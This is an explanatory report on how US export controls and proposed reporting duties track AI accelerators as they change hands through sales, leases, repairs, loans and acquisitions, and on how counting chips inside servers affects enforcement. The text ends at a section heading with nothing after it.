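# AI accelerators changing hands inside servers, leases and corporate acquisitions

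## What must be reported when AI chips change hands

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor, such as Nvidia's H100, used to train and run artificial intelligence models. One server usually holds several accelerators, and a large data center can hold thousands of servers. An accelerator may pass from the manufacturer to a server maker, then to a data center company and later to a second-hand buyer, and at any stage someone other than the owner may use it. Transfer reporting is meant to keep an authority informed of these movements.

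Governments care about who holds the chips because training an advanced model takes very large numbers of them and few companies sell them. Convergence Analysis, a research group that examined the case for a US chip registry before the 2024 election, put the combined market share of Nvidia and AMD in high-end AI chips above 95 per cent. Chips such as the H100 cannot be copied the way a public dataset or a published algorithm can. An authority that knows where the accelerators are and who owns them therefore has a rough idea of who could train a powerful model.

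The United States has a more immediate reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on AI chips, has tried for several years to keep the most advanced ones from China. As BIS tightened those controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this mainly to data centers that sold computing to Chinese customers, and probably partly to chips that were sent on to China. Import statistics can't distinguish the two because they don't track chips after they enter a country. Distinguishing them requires knowing who received the chips, who uses them and who owns the recipient.

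A transfer report is a notice to an authority that a tracked item has passed from one party to another. It is usually filed after the transfer, which stands whether or not an official reads the report. An export licence, by contrast, is a permission that the exporter needs before the goods move, and BIS can refuse it. For example, under a rule in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January, covering certain advanced computing commodities, a third-party laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The licence applicant must also list remote end users who are in China, Russia and six other places, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) has its headquarters there.

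Location verification establishes only where a chip is. A chip can stay in the same rack in Osaka while its owner, its user and its owner's parent company all change, and a location check would return the same reading throughout.

### The monthly report for five countries

The closest thing to a transfer report now in force is a reporting duty in the interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (the Remote Access Rule), which BIS published on 19 November 2026 with immediate effect. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule aims to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. Most of the attention has gone to a new control on data centers that serve Chinese and other restricted customers, rather than to the reporting duty, which is in a different part of the rule.

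BIS now requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced computing items to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a higher risk there of chips being diverted to people who aren't allowed to have them. The Secretary of Commerce may add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS decides applications case by case. It weighs the effect on US security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's own export controls and the country's coordination with BIS on enforcement (National Law Review, 2026).

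The words "or within" matter because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, can require a licence even when an item crosses no border. Under the EAR, a transfer (in-country) is a change in the end use or end user of an item inside one foreign country. A data center company in Johor may thus need a US licence to sell its servers to another company there.

There is an exclusion from the licence requirement, and the report is its price. No licence is necessary under the five-country rule where the ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters in the United States, or has an ultimate parent there, provided that the reports required by the new §743.10 of the EAR reach BIS every month. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) puts the duty on the exporter, reexporter or transferor, that is, on the party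 that hands the items over. The deadline is the first business day of the following month, so a transfer on 3 March has to be in BIS's hands at the start of April. On National Law Review's account the filer must state:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users;
- the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code that decides which controls apply, down to the paragraph;
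- the product name and SKU, the seller's code for a particular model or configuration;
- the total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power;
- the quantity;
- the date of the transaction.

The field for ultimate parents is important because an official in Washington may not recognize the name of a newly formed company in Singapore, and because the exclusion depends on where the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The report does not list serial numbers, so BIS can learn from it that 100 units of a certain model went from one company to another on a certain day, but not which 100. If an inspector later found one of them in a warehouse in Shenzhen, he could use §743.10 filings alone to narrow the search to the companies that had received that model, but he would need the manufacturer's or the seller's records to go further.

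On paper, BIS should learn of nearly every transfer within the five countries. A transfer to a company without American headquarters or an American ultimate parent generally needs a licence, so BIS learns of it through the application. Transfers to American-owned companies must be reported monthly. A few licence exceptions remain, so some transfers may require neither an application nor a monthly report. The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the reporting fields.

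Elsewhere, less has to be reported. BIS requires licences for shipments to several other groups of countries, including those under a US arms embargo, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates. BIS also requires a licence for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, wherever the company receives the chips. This requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS confirmed it in guidance that National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) dates to 31 May 2026. ArentFox Schiff also describe a quarterly report at §743.9(b), but it is tied to "authorized" chip designers and so concerns a chip's origin more than its current holder. Under these rules, BIS gets no notice of an ordinary resale in, say, Japan or Germany between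 two companies with no restricted parent or customers.

### Sales inside the United States, and Malaysia's disclosure duty

If a company in Texas sells 100 servers to a company in Ohio, the seller does not have to file a §743.10 report with BIS. The report covers five foreign countries, and the EAR define a transfer (in-country) as one that takes place within a foreign country. There seems to be no other general federal duty to report such a sale. Convergence Analysis wrote that registration and transfer reporting would require new legislation or an executive order, which implies that no such duty existed at the time, and the Remote Access Rule did not add one. The group did find a domestic precedent in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on military goods, which already require American organisations to report transfers of certain defense-related articles.

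Malaysia will require reports on a different event. In November 2026 its trade minister announced that data centers there will have to disclose their imports of GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip to which the H100 belongs) and their power use. The Vanguard USA (2026) mentions the announcement in one sentence, without a start date, a size threshold or the name of the receiving authority, so any conclusions from it are tentative. Requiring both disclosures makes sense, because a data center that draws far more electricity than its declared chips could consume probably has undeclared ones. But unless the government defines the duty to disclose imports more broadly, it would cover only the hardware's arrival in Malaysia and miss a later sale from one Malaysian data center to another. Section 743.10 and the five-country licence requirement cover such sales.

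### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, introduced in the House on 15 May 2025 as H.R. 3447. The text is in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws and bills. The bill would mainly require advanced chips, and computers that contain them, to have location verification before they go abroad. Anyone with a licence or other authorization to export, reexport or transfer such a product would also have to report promptly to the head of BIS if they obtained credible information that the product was not at the location given in the application, that it "has been diverted" to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to.

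This is a duty to report irregularities, and a lawful sale is not obviously an irregularity. The first two triggers depend on comparing the present facts with a licence application, which does not exist if the original shipment needed no licence. If there was an application, much depends on the word "diverted", which the bill does not define. Suppose an exporter learns that its customer has openly resold the servers to another respectable firm in the same building. The location is unchanged and the user is new, but careful lawyers could disagree about whether an open resale is diversion. The duty covers only what the exporter learns, and this provision, at least, does not require it to investigate.

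*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a later and longer version, changed the duty considerably. Representative Huizenga offered it on 28 June 2026 for inclusion in the annual defense bill.

| | H.R. 3447 (May 2025) | Defense bill amendment (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Is a report compulsory? | Yes; the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" it within 180 days | Not necessarily; the final rule, due within a year, "may include" it |
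| What sets it off? | Wrong location, diversion to another user, or tampering | A security mechanism fails to confirm that the chip has not illegally gone to a destination of concern; evidence of tampering counts |
| Who reports? | The holder of a licence or other authorization | The rule is to settle this |
| Who supplies data for a record of chips? | Holders of a licence or other authorization | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer |
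| Chips inside the United States | The duties attach to exports, reexports and transfers abroad | The text expressly leaves them out |

For chips that change hands, the loss of the second trigger matters most. Under the 2025 text, a chip with the wrong user could trigger a report even if it was in the right building. The June text covers only chips that have gone illegally to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that the Secretary of Commerce designates. A transfer between two companies in Japan would not have to be reported under that text.

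Both versions also let the Secretary verify the ownership and location of chips abroad, and keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. This power could matter more than the reporting duty. If the Commerce Department used it fully, it would in effect have a registry, and the June text lets the department demand information from a much wider range of companies. But neither version requires the Secretary to use the power, or requires an owner to report a sale without being asked.

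The Act was not law on 4 December 2026. That day the journalist Maggie Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reported that Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach it to the final defense package. Negotiators expected to release the package within days. Congress still had to pass it, as it has passed a defense authorization every year for half a century. Eastland's sources spoke of minimal changes to the bill. She describes it as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad, which fits the June text better than the 2025 text. She does not mention the reporting duty, so it was still unknown whether the final wording makes a report compulsory.

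### Proposals for a registry

Researchers had asked for something more comprehensive well before these bills. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a framework for enforcing rules on large training runs, in which firmware on the chips would record snapshots of their work and developers would have to show that the snapshots belonged to a permitted run. The scheme fails if a developer can hide some of its chips, so Shavit wanted a directory of chip owners that an inspector could use to check that a developer had declared all its training. The directory would need to record each change of owner. However, a developer that rents every chip it uses would not appear in it.

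Convergence Analysis, in a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, outlined a version closer to existing US law. BIS would require manufacturers to register high-end chips and would then require reports whenever those chips changed hands. Convergence thought registration would be easy, since two or three American vendors account for nearly the whole market. It thought reporting would be hard, especially for transfers between two foreign companies, for which it found no precedent. BIS would have to rely on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, and threaten to cut off companies that did not report from American supply chains. Convergence expected substantial resistance from allies who would see this as American surveillance of their firms.

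The Remote Access Rule has since moved partly in that direction by another means. A Malaysian company that transfers chips to an American group's Malaysian subsidiary must now either ensure that the §743.10 report is filed or get a licence, even though both companies are established abroad. BIS gained this leverage by first requiring a licence and then accepting a report instead. It could do the same in other countries, with the diplomatic drawbacks that Convergence predicted. Convergence's other forecasts have been less accurate. It expected any near-term policy to omit on-chip security features, which it considered hard to implement and easy to bypass, and it doubted that Congress would act soon. Congress has instead come close to passing a bill that focuses on security mechanisms and gives transfer reporting only a minor role.

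It is harder to judge how much a registry would achieve. Convergence predicted that smuggling would probably fall immediately, but no trial has tested this, and smugglers would have every reason to file false entries. Having both sides confirm each transfer would guard against this, because a seller acting alone could report a sale that never took place and keep the chips. The §743.10 duty falls on the party that hands over the chips. Convergence also argued that a registry would do little harm to innovation because it restricts nothing by itself. Critics can fairly reply that it would make later restrictions much easier to impose, such as a cap on the computing power one company may hold, and Convergence itself counts that among the attractions. Convergence judged BIS severely underfunded for the job, and an executive order cannot ordinarily supply the funds.

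### A company in Japan with 800 accelerators

All these duties and proposals depend on someone being able to recognise when a chip changes hands. In the example used here to test that assumption, a data center company in Japan owns 100 servers with eight Nvidia H100s each, or 800 accelerators in all. Japan is not one of the five countries in the November rule, so the example tests how US controls work when the destination alone is not a concern. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s. At that rate, the company's servers total about 12.8 million TPP, just above the level at which the Remote Access Rule's data center control can apply.

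Four things may happen to the servers. The company may sell them whole to another operator, which transfers both legal ownership and physical custody of the chips without anyone handling a chip separately from its server. It may lease them for three years to a firm that installs them in its own building but never owns them. It may keep the servers where they are and rent out their computing over the internet, so that a customer outside Japan can decide what the 800 chips do. Or the company's shareholders may sell the company itself, in which case the servers stay in the same racks and the same company still owns them, but its new parent may have its headquarters in another country.

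## Title, possession, control and use: what the law counts as a transfer

A party can "have" a chip in more than one sense, which is why the four things that may happen to the Japanese company's servers differ. Title is legal ownership of the hardware. Possession is physical custody of it, whoever owns it. Control is the power to decide who uses it and for what. Use is running computations on it, whether on site or remotely.

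In an ordinary cash sale, the buyer gets title, possession, control and use at about the same time, so a rule that tracks one of them also tracks the others. But each can also pass alone. If the company sells its 100 servers to an investor in Tokyo and immediately rents them back, only title passes. If it moves the servers into another firm's hall but keeps running them from its own office, that firm gains possession and little else. If it hires a manager to choose the customers and set the terms, it gives up control, though the servers, the building and (for a time) the customers stay the same. When one customer's contract ends and another's begins, use passes to the new customer, but the company still decides who may rent.

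### Three definitions in the EAR

The EAR attach licence requirements to three main events. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), an export is mainly "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", by any means. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is also a "deemed export", but this rule does not cover hardware, so a foreign engineer who works on an H100 in Texas has not received an export of the chip. Stops in transit do not change the destination, so a server shipped to Osaka through Singapore is an export to Japan.

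BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* applies the same physical test to items already abroad. A reexport is an actual shipment or transmission "from one foreign country to another foreign country" of an item subject to the EAR, meaning one within BIS's jurisdiction. If the Japanese company sends ten servers from its hall in Osaka to its hall in Seoul, it reexports them, even though it keeps title, possession, control and use.

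BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines the third event, a transfer (in-country), as "a change in end use or end user of an item" that takes place "within the same foreign country". The item does not have to move, and the text does not mention title, possession or control. Its one exception, in §734.18(a)(3), concerns technology and software, so it does not apply to servers. In November 2026, BIS relied on the "end use" half of the definition when it declared that a data center's switch to a prohibited end use is itself a transfer.

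The purpose of the term "transfer" explains its wording. BIS revised the term in *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008), as part of tightening controls meant to keep goods out of weapons proliferation. BIS also made clear in that rule that once it has told a party that it needs a licence, the party may not complete even a transfer already in transit. An official trying to prevent proliferation wants to know what the goods will do and for whom, and the name on the bill of sale is at most a clue to that.

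Meeting one of the three definitions does not by itself create a duty. In its guidance for companies abroad, BIS advises only that they "may need" a licence to reexport or transfer an item, depending on the item, its destination and the parties involved. For instance, an ordinary resale of servers from one Japanese operator to another is a transfer, but nobody has to report it. A sale that changes neither the end user nor the end use isn't a transfer, even in the five countries covered by the November rule. If an operator in Johor sells its servers to a local investor and immediately rents them back, it has, on the plain wording, made no transfer to license or report.

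### Who the end user is

Much depends on who the end user is. A licence application under the EAR lists the purchaser, the ultimate consignee (the party abroad that finally receives the goods) and the end user separately. The EAR define the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the items. Forwarding agents and other intermediaries do not count as end users, but one company may fill all three roles.

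Defining the end user as the party that receives and uses an item works for a machine tool, because the same factory does both. In a data center, the operator receives the servers, but its customers use most of the computing power without receiving any hardware. The operator is arguably the end user because it runs the machines to sell a service, and that is the natural reading if receipt is essential. But it also arguably resembles an intermediary, since it runs other people's computations.

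BIS has moved some way towards the second view, at least for Chinese and other restricted-country companies. The licence requirement that has covered them since 2023 applies to chips exported, reexported or transferred "for an entity" of that kind. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now reads the phrase to cover any company that directly or indirectly bought the chips or is the "exclusive or primary" remote end user, with more than 50 per cent of the data center's computing. If all 800 of the Japanese company's accelerators count equally, a Chinese customer would have to use at least 401 to meet that remote-use test. Three Chinese customers using a third each would not meet it, though BIS's separate 12 million TPP control might still apply.

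That reading is limited as a definition because it interprets one phrase in one control and doesn't help decide whether a Japanese operator or its German customer is the end user under §734.16. Morrison Foerster also call BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier remote-access deployments "contestable". A January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip exports to China avoids the difficulty by treating the two roles separately. The ultimate consignee holds the chips and must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. That seems the better drafting because it doesn't use one label for two parties.

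### The spacecraft clause

Ownership does matter under the EAR for one class of goods, spacecraft. Under §734.13(a)(3), a person in the United States exports a spacecraft by transferring its "registration, control, or ownership" to certain foreign recipients, and any one of the three is enough. For spacecraft that carry out logistics, assembly or servicing in space, which are not eligible for a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, the recipient can be a person in, or a national of, any other country. For all other spacecraft, the clause applies only if the recipient is in, or a national of, a country under a US arms embargo. A Texas company that transfers ownership of a satellite to a buyer in Beijing has therefore exported it, even if the satellite stays in orbit. The definition of reexport has a matching clause, with the same embargo condition, for transfers by people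 outside the United States (BIS 2016).

There is no such clause for chips partly because a chip can be shipped to its buyer, while an orbiting satellite cannot. Section 734.18 also expressly provides that launching a spacecraft is not an export. Without the ownership clause, an American firm could therefore launch a satellite and sell it in orbit without meeting the definition of an export.

History probably explains the rest of the difference between the rules for satellites and chips. Satellites used to fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which treat transferring the registration, control or ownership of an aircraft, vessel or satellite to a foreign person as an export. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) brought under BIS control the spacecraft that the President had decided no longer belonged on the munitions list, and it seems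 to have kept the older idea of a transfer. Chips came under BIS control by another route. They were shipped to new owners and no state kept a register of them, so a test based on shipment and end use must have looked sufficient. This explanation is an inference from the wording and dates of the rules.

A hall of 800 accelerators in Osaka is like a satellite in that its value lies in what a distant operator can make it do, and a buyer can take it over without anyone moving it. That is an argument for a chip clause like the one for spacecraft, under which a change of ownership or control can count as an export. But ownership and control of data center hardware change all the time for ordinary financial reasons, and a clause as wide as the one for servicing spacecraft would turn every sale to a foreign leasing company into an export. The narrower half of the spacecraft clause would be a more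 sensible model, since it applies only to recipients in or from embargoed countries. Even then, "control" would need a definition, if only to settle whether it covers the purchase of the company that owns the chips.

It is less certain that BIS could write such a clause without Congress. BIS (1996) states at the opening of Part 734 that the part describes how far BIS has used its legal authority, not the limits of that authority, so the silence on chips does not prove that BIS lacks the power. But WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), doubts whether current law supports every part of the remote access controls, and a rule about bare ownership could meet the same objection.

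### "Acquire, develop, or possess"

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to obtain reports from companies and others that "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale computing cluster. The reports were to include each cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Until Commerce set another threshold, the duty applied only to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. National Law Review gives one H100 a TPP of 15,832. TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, so at 8 bits an H100 performs 15,832 ÷ 8 = 1,979 trillion operations per second. A cluster would need about 50,500 H100s to reach the threshold, and the Japanese company has 800, or 1.6 per cent of that number.

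The reporting requirement's verbs are more useful here than its number. "Acquire" covers a buyer, and "possess" covers a lessee or anyone else with custody. Because possession is ongoing, a company that had owned its cluster for years would also have had to report it, which would have given the government an initial inventory.

BIS's proposed rule of September 2024 changed the last verb. It would have required reports from US persons "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster above the threshold, or planning to do so within six months. Coming into possession is an event, so on a literal reading a company that already held its cluster and did nothing new would have had nothing to report under that heading. This change moved the duty closer to a transfer report, but the recipient would still have filed it, unlike the report under §743.10. Recipients' reports show where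 hardware has arrived but not who gave it up, so officials would have had to work out for themselves that a cluster had shrunk since the previous year.

The verbs also didn't cover a customer that rents computing over the internet, because such a customer doesn't acquire or possess the machines. But the proposed rule would separately have required anyone within its scope who conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations to notify BIS, whether they owned the hardware or rented it. BIS had not made the rule final when the order was revoked.

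### Repairs, shared buildings, loans and paper sales

The table applies the EAR definitions to events in which the relations come apart. It assumes that the hardware stays in Japan.

| Event | What passes | Is it a transfer (in-country)? |
|---|---|---|
| A repair shop takes in a server | Possession, for a while | No; the shop does not use it |
| The owner moves a server into another firm's building | Possession, at least in part | No, if the same party uses it for the same purpose |
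| A lender takes a security interest | Nothing before default, or title alone, depending on the form | No |
| The lender repossesses the server | Possession and control; title may follow | Unclear until somebody runs the server again |
| The owner sells a server on paper and keeps running it | Title | Probably not |
| The owner sells a server on paper and the buyer takes over the running | Title, control and usually use | Yes, although the server stays in its rack |

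Repair within one country is mostly harmless, but sending a server across a border for repair can require a licence. If the nearest qualified workshop is in Singapore, sending the server there is a reexport to one of the five countries in the November rule, and the company needs a licence unless an exclusion or exception applies. The return journey is a second reexport. Repair also gives a thief a good excuse for a missing chip, because workshops often replace a faulty unit instead of mending it. The owner then has a different chip while the old one, perhaps only slightly damaged, stays at the workshop, and a report that counts units by model would show no change.

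A repairer can also violate the EAR without any new transfer. General Prohibition Ten forbids people to finance, store, use or service an item, among other things, if they know that someone has violated the EAR in connection with it. In its May 2026 guidance, quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), BIS told "bona fide" data center operators, without defining "bona fide", that the guidance did not require them to stop the "use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of their chips until further notice.

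When a server sits in another firm's building, it is unclear which firm possesses it. The building's operator controls the keys, guards and power supply, while the server's owner has the passwords. Contracts usually leave the hardware in the owner's name and may let the building's staff touch it only on request. This is an easy case for an export lawyer because the end user has not changed, but it is harder for an inspector. The owner can truthfully say that it owns 100 servers without having seen them for a year, and the building's operator, which could quietly remove them, appears nowhere in the transaction.

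A lender takes a security interest in accelerators to protect its loan, not because it wants the chips or their computing. It has a right to the hardware if the borrower defaults, and until then the borrower goes on using it as before. US firearms law, by contrast, expressly counts pledging as a transfer. Some loans also transfer title without changing who uses the hardware. Under the Japanese Civil Code, a true pledge of goods requires the lender to take possession, which does not work for a borrower that needs its servers running. Japanese lenders therefore often use *jōto tanpo*, in which the borrower transfers title to the lender as security but keeps the goods. If the company in the example borrowed this way, a registry based on title would record a bank as the new owner of 800 accelerators. A registry based on end use would correctly record no change, because the company would still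 be using them.

If the borrower defaults, the position reverses. The lender collects the servers, or has the locks changed, and now decides what happens to them. It is unclear whether the end user has changed, because the borrower has stopped using the servers and the lender has not started. One lawyer could argue that going from computing to storage changes the end use, and another that storage only interrupts it. The eventual buyer will clearly be a new end user, but the hardware may first spend months in a warehouse, where it would be convenient to divert because the lender mainly wants its money back quickly. If the lender is a Chinese bank, the seizure's need for a US licence also depends on whether it counts as a change of end user or end use, since the restriction on companies headquartered in China applies to transfers in Japan as well.

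The definitions are weakest when chips are sold without being moved. Suppose the Tokyo investor that buys the 100 servers and rents them back belongs to a group headquartered in Beijing. If it had bought the chips before they left the United States, BIS would treat the shipment as one "for" a Chinese company, because the phrase "for an entity" now covers purchasers. But the requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers, and here the chips are already in their racks, with the same operator serving the same customers. On the plain wording, none of the three events has occurred, so the phrase does not apply. BIS could argue that the new owner has become an end user, or that earning rent for a Chinese group is a new end use, but both arguments stretch the words. As the text stands, whether the requirement applies to a Chinese purchaser may depend on whether it signs the contract before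 or after delivery.

### Custody for diversion, control for training

A reporting rule meant to find diverted hardware should track possession, because diversion is physical. A front company can hold valid title in Kuala Lumpur while the chips sit in Shenzhen, and a rule based on use would depend on knowing the true end user, whom smugglers conceal. Inspectors can ask the party with custody to show them the serial numbers. The rule would have to cover storage, repossession and moves into other firms' buildings, none of which the EAR reliably treat as transfers. It could exempt short repairs if the hardware returned has the same serial number. A lender's paper title could go unreported without much loss.

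Possession is a poor guide to who can train a large model. Suppose that the Japanese company keeps 50 servers at home and puts 50 in a neighbour's hall. A custody record shows two holders with about 6.3 million TPP each, roughly half the Remote Access Rule's threshold of 12 million. Yet the company can still use all 800 accelerators for one job if it links the sites. A custody record can just as easily overstate a holder's computing power. A building operator with ten tenants, each owning ten such servers, appears to hold 100 servers but may be unable to run any program on them.

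For that purpose the rule should follow control, added up across every site where a party has it. Use is closer to the actual training, but customers can change by the hour, and reporting each change would give the authority too many trivial entries. Control changes less often, but it is harder to see because it depends on contracts and administrator accounts, and it can be divided. A customer that rents all 800 accelerators for a year decides what they compute, while the company decides whether to renew. A workable rule would probably have to name both the customer and the company, with a minimum share of the computing or a minimum contract length for the customer, much as BIS has done with its 50 per cent test. The EAR's test of end use and end user fits this second purpose better than the first, which is awkward because BIS also uses the EAR to catch smugglers.

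## Chips that move inside servers

Whether a reporting rule follows custody or control, someone has to count the accelerators, which data center companies usually buy already installed in servers. The Japanese company bought 100 servers containing 800 H100s. If it sells them, the invoice will probably list 100 servers and may not mention the H100s. Such a sale could defeat a rule because the export controls might stop applying to a chip once someone builds it into a larger product, or because the authority might lose count of chips that the controls still cover.

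### From the chip to the rack

In a large server, an H100 comes as a module, which is a small circuit board holding a processor packaged with stacks of fast memory. A server maker fixes eight modules to a baseboard, whose switch chips let them exchange data quickly, and installs the baseboard in a chassis with ordinary processors, network cards, cooling and power supplies. Technicians can replace a single module, so the other seven can still be used if one accelerator fails.

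Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 is a complete rack that a customer can order as a single product. It holds 18 trays with four Blackwell accelerators each, 72 in all, and cabling lets them work almost as one machine. Each accelerator is two pieces of silicon in one package, so the total is 72 if packages are counted and 144 if pieces are. In 2025 Nvidia announced the equivalent rack of the next generation as the NVL144, counting the pieces, and later renamed it NVL72, counting the packages. A rule that said only "chip" could be read either way.

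The module, the baseboard, the chassis and the rack each have a serial number. An inspector in a warehouse can read the chassis number without opening anything, but it identifies only the chassis. He needs the server maker's build records to learn which modules should be inside. He then has to open the server, or switch it on and read the modules' serial numbers with software, to check which ones are actually there.

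Recent accelerators also have a cryptographic identity, which is harder to fake than a serial number that can be copied onto a new label. Each accelerator contains a secret key. A verifier sends it a random number, the accelerator signs the number with the key, and the verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. Only the accelerator with the key can produce the signature. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who said that, according to Nvidia's own documentation, its processors already contain the necessary key. An accelerator must be powered up to respond, so this method doesn't work for accelerators in sealed boxes in storage.

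The accelerator is the best unit for a register because it is the smallest part that has both a serial number and a key, and it keeps both when moved to another server.

### How the export controls follow a chip into a product

BIS controls advanced chips under ECCN 3A090 and the computers and assemblies that contain them under 4A090. It first issued these controls in October 2022 and revised them a year later in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A computer falls under 4A090 if any chip in it meets the 3A090 limits, so a server with a single H100 is covered. BIS also added paragraphs ending in ".z" to other entries in its control list, because exporters might otherwise classify a server by another feature, such as its encryption. An item listed mainly for its encryption goes in the ".z" paragraph if it also meets the 3A090 or 4A090 criteria, and the chip controls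 then apply to it.

Many of these products have never been in the United States. TSMC makes the H100's processor in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese firm may build the server. BIS regulates such a chip through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. National Law Review reports that BIS kept this rule worldwide for advanced computing when, in November 2026, it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's system of country tiers. A foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR stays subject to them after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made board, server or other item. So if the Japanese company's H100s came under the EAR in Taiwan, they remained subject to them after being installed in servers.

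BIS applies the same approach to some parts smaller than an accelerator. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory stacks, the fast memory packaged with AI processors, to the advanced computing product rule under ECCN 3A090.c, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Memory can't run a model by itself, though, and the Remote Access Rule's data center control doesn't cover 3A090.c.

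A seller might also try the de minimis exemption, under which a foreign-made product generally falls outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value (10 per cent for a few embargoed destinations). An eight-H100 server would rarely qualify, since the accelerators account for most of its price, but a larger product might. For example, a foreign company could build a data center in a shipping container, with its own power and cooling, and sell it for $10 million. If the US-origin accelerators inside are worth $2 million, they are 20 per cent of the value. The Remote Access Rule removes the exemption only if the reexporter or transferor knows that the product is going to a prohibited data center use, meaning one that gives restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The product rule has no such knowledge condition, but it concerns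 chips made abroad.

So a server containing an H100 nearly always needs whatever licence the chip would need on its own for the same buyer and destination. The company in Osaka can sell either one to an ordinary Japanese operator without a licence, but needs a licence to sell either one to the local subsidiary of a Chinese group. The weak point is that the ECCN does not reflect how many chips a server contains. A server with one H100 has the same ECCN as a server with eight, and the code changes only when someone removes the last H100.

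### What "quantity: 100" can mean

The monthly report under §743.10, which applies in five countries but not in Japan, includes the SKU, the ECCN, the TPP and the quantity. If the seller counts by product, three very different transactions can have the same reported quantity. The totals below use National Law Review's figure of 15,832 TPP for an H100, and about 40,000 for each accelerator in the GB200 rack, based on Nvidia's published speed for 8-bit arithmetic.

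| Product sold | Quantity reported | Accelerators | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose H100 modules | 100 | 100 | 1.6 million |
| Servers with eight H100s | 100 | 800 | 12.7 million |
| GB200 NVL72 racks | 100 | 7,200 | about 288 million |

The servers' total is slightly below the 12.8 million TPP that a rounder conversion gives, but still above the Remote Access Rule's threshold of 12 million. Passing that threshold takes 95 such servers but only five GB200 racks. Five racks contain 360 chips, so an official who read a quantity of five as five chips would badly undercount them.

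The other fields help up to a point. The ECCN distinguishes a chip from a computer, and an official with the manufacturer's catalogue can look up a SKU's configuration. The TPP field would resolve the ambiguity if every filer gave the total for the shipment, but BIS defines TPP for a single chip. A filer who enters 15,832 beside a quantity of 100 eight-chip servers understates their computing power by a factor of eight. BIS could remove the doubt by adding a field for the number of accelerators in each unit.

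Trade documents often identify a server but not the chips inside it. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a US indictment that includes a December 2023 purchase order for model SYS-821GE-TNHR. CRN matched the number to a server on the website of Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer that prosecutors in that case have not accused of wrongdoing. Super Micro has sold that model with either eight H100s or eight H200s, so the model number alone doesn't show which chips a server contains. The two chips have the same TPP, but the H200 has more memory.

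The description may also be false. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) covers the case of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan who dealt in H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said the shipping papers described the chips as other hardware, including computer servers. An official who assumed that each declared server held eight accelerators would have drawn the wrong conclusion from those papers too.

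Counts by SKU become less reliable as servers age. Suppose that 5 per cent of the Japanese company's modules, or 40, fail each year and the manufacturer replaces them under warranty. After three years, up to 120 of the 800 serial numbers in a module register based on the original delivery list would be out of date, although the company would still have 800 accelerators in 100 servers. A register of chassis numbers would still be accurate. Unless the company had reported each replacement, an inspector using the module register could not tell whether a missing module had been replaced or stolen.

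Removal before resale is worse because it changes the total. Suppose the company takes two of the eight modules out of each server, then sells all 100 servers. The SKU and the number of servers may be unchanged, so an official would infer that the buyer had received 800 accelerators. The buyer would have only 600, and the seller would still hold 200 that no longer appear under its name. Export controls would still apply to those 200 as loose 3A090 items, but nobody would be looking for them. An honest buyer would notice the empty slots and complain, but one working with the seller would not. Having both parties confirm the sale adds little if they confirm only the number of servers.

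Much smaller removals can matter near a threshold. If 43 modules disappear from the company's halls, the remaining 757 total just under 12 million TPP, but the company still has 100 servers.

### The servers that prosecutors say went to China

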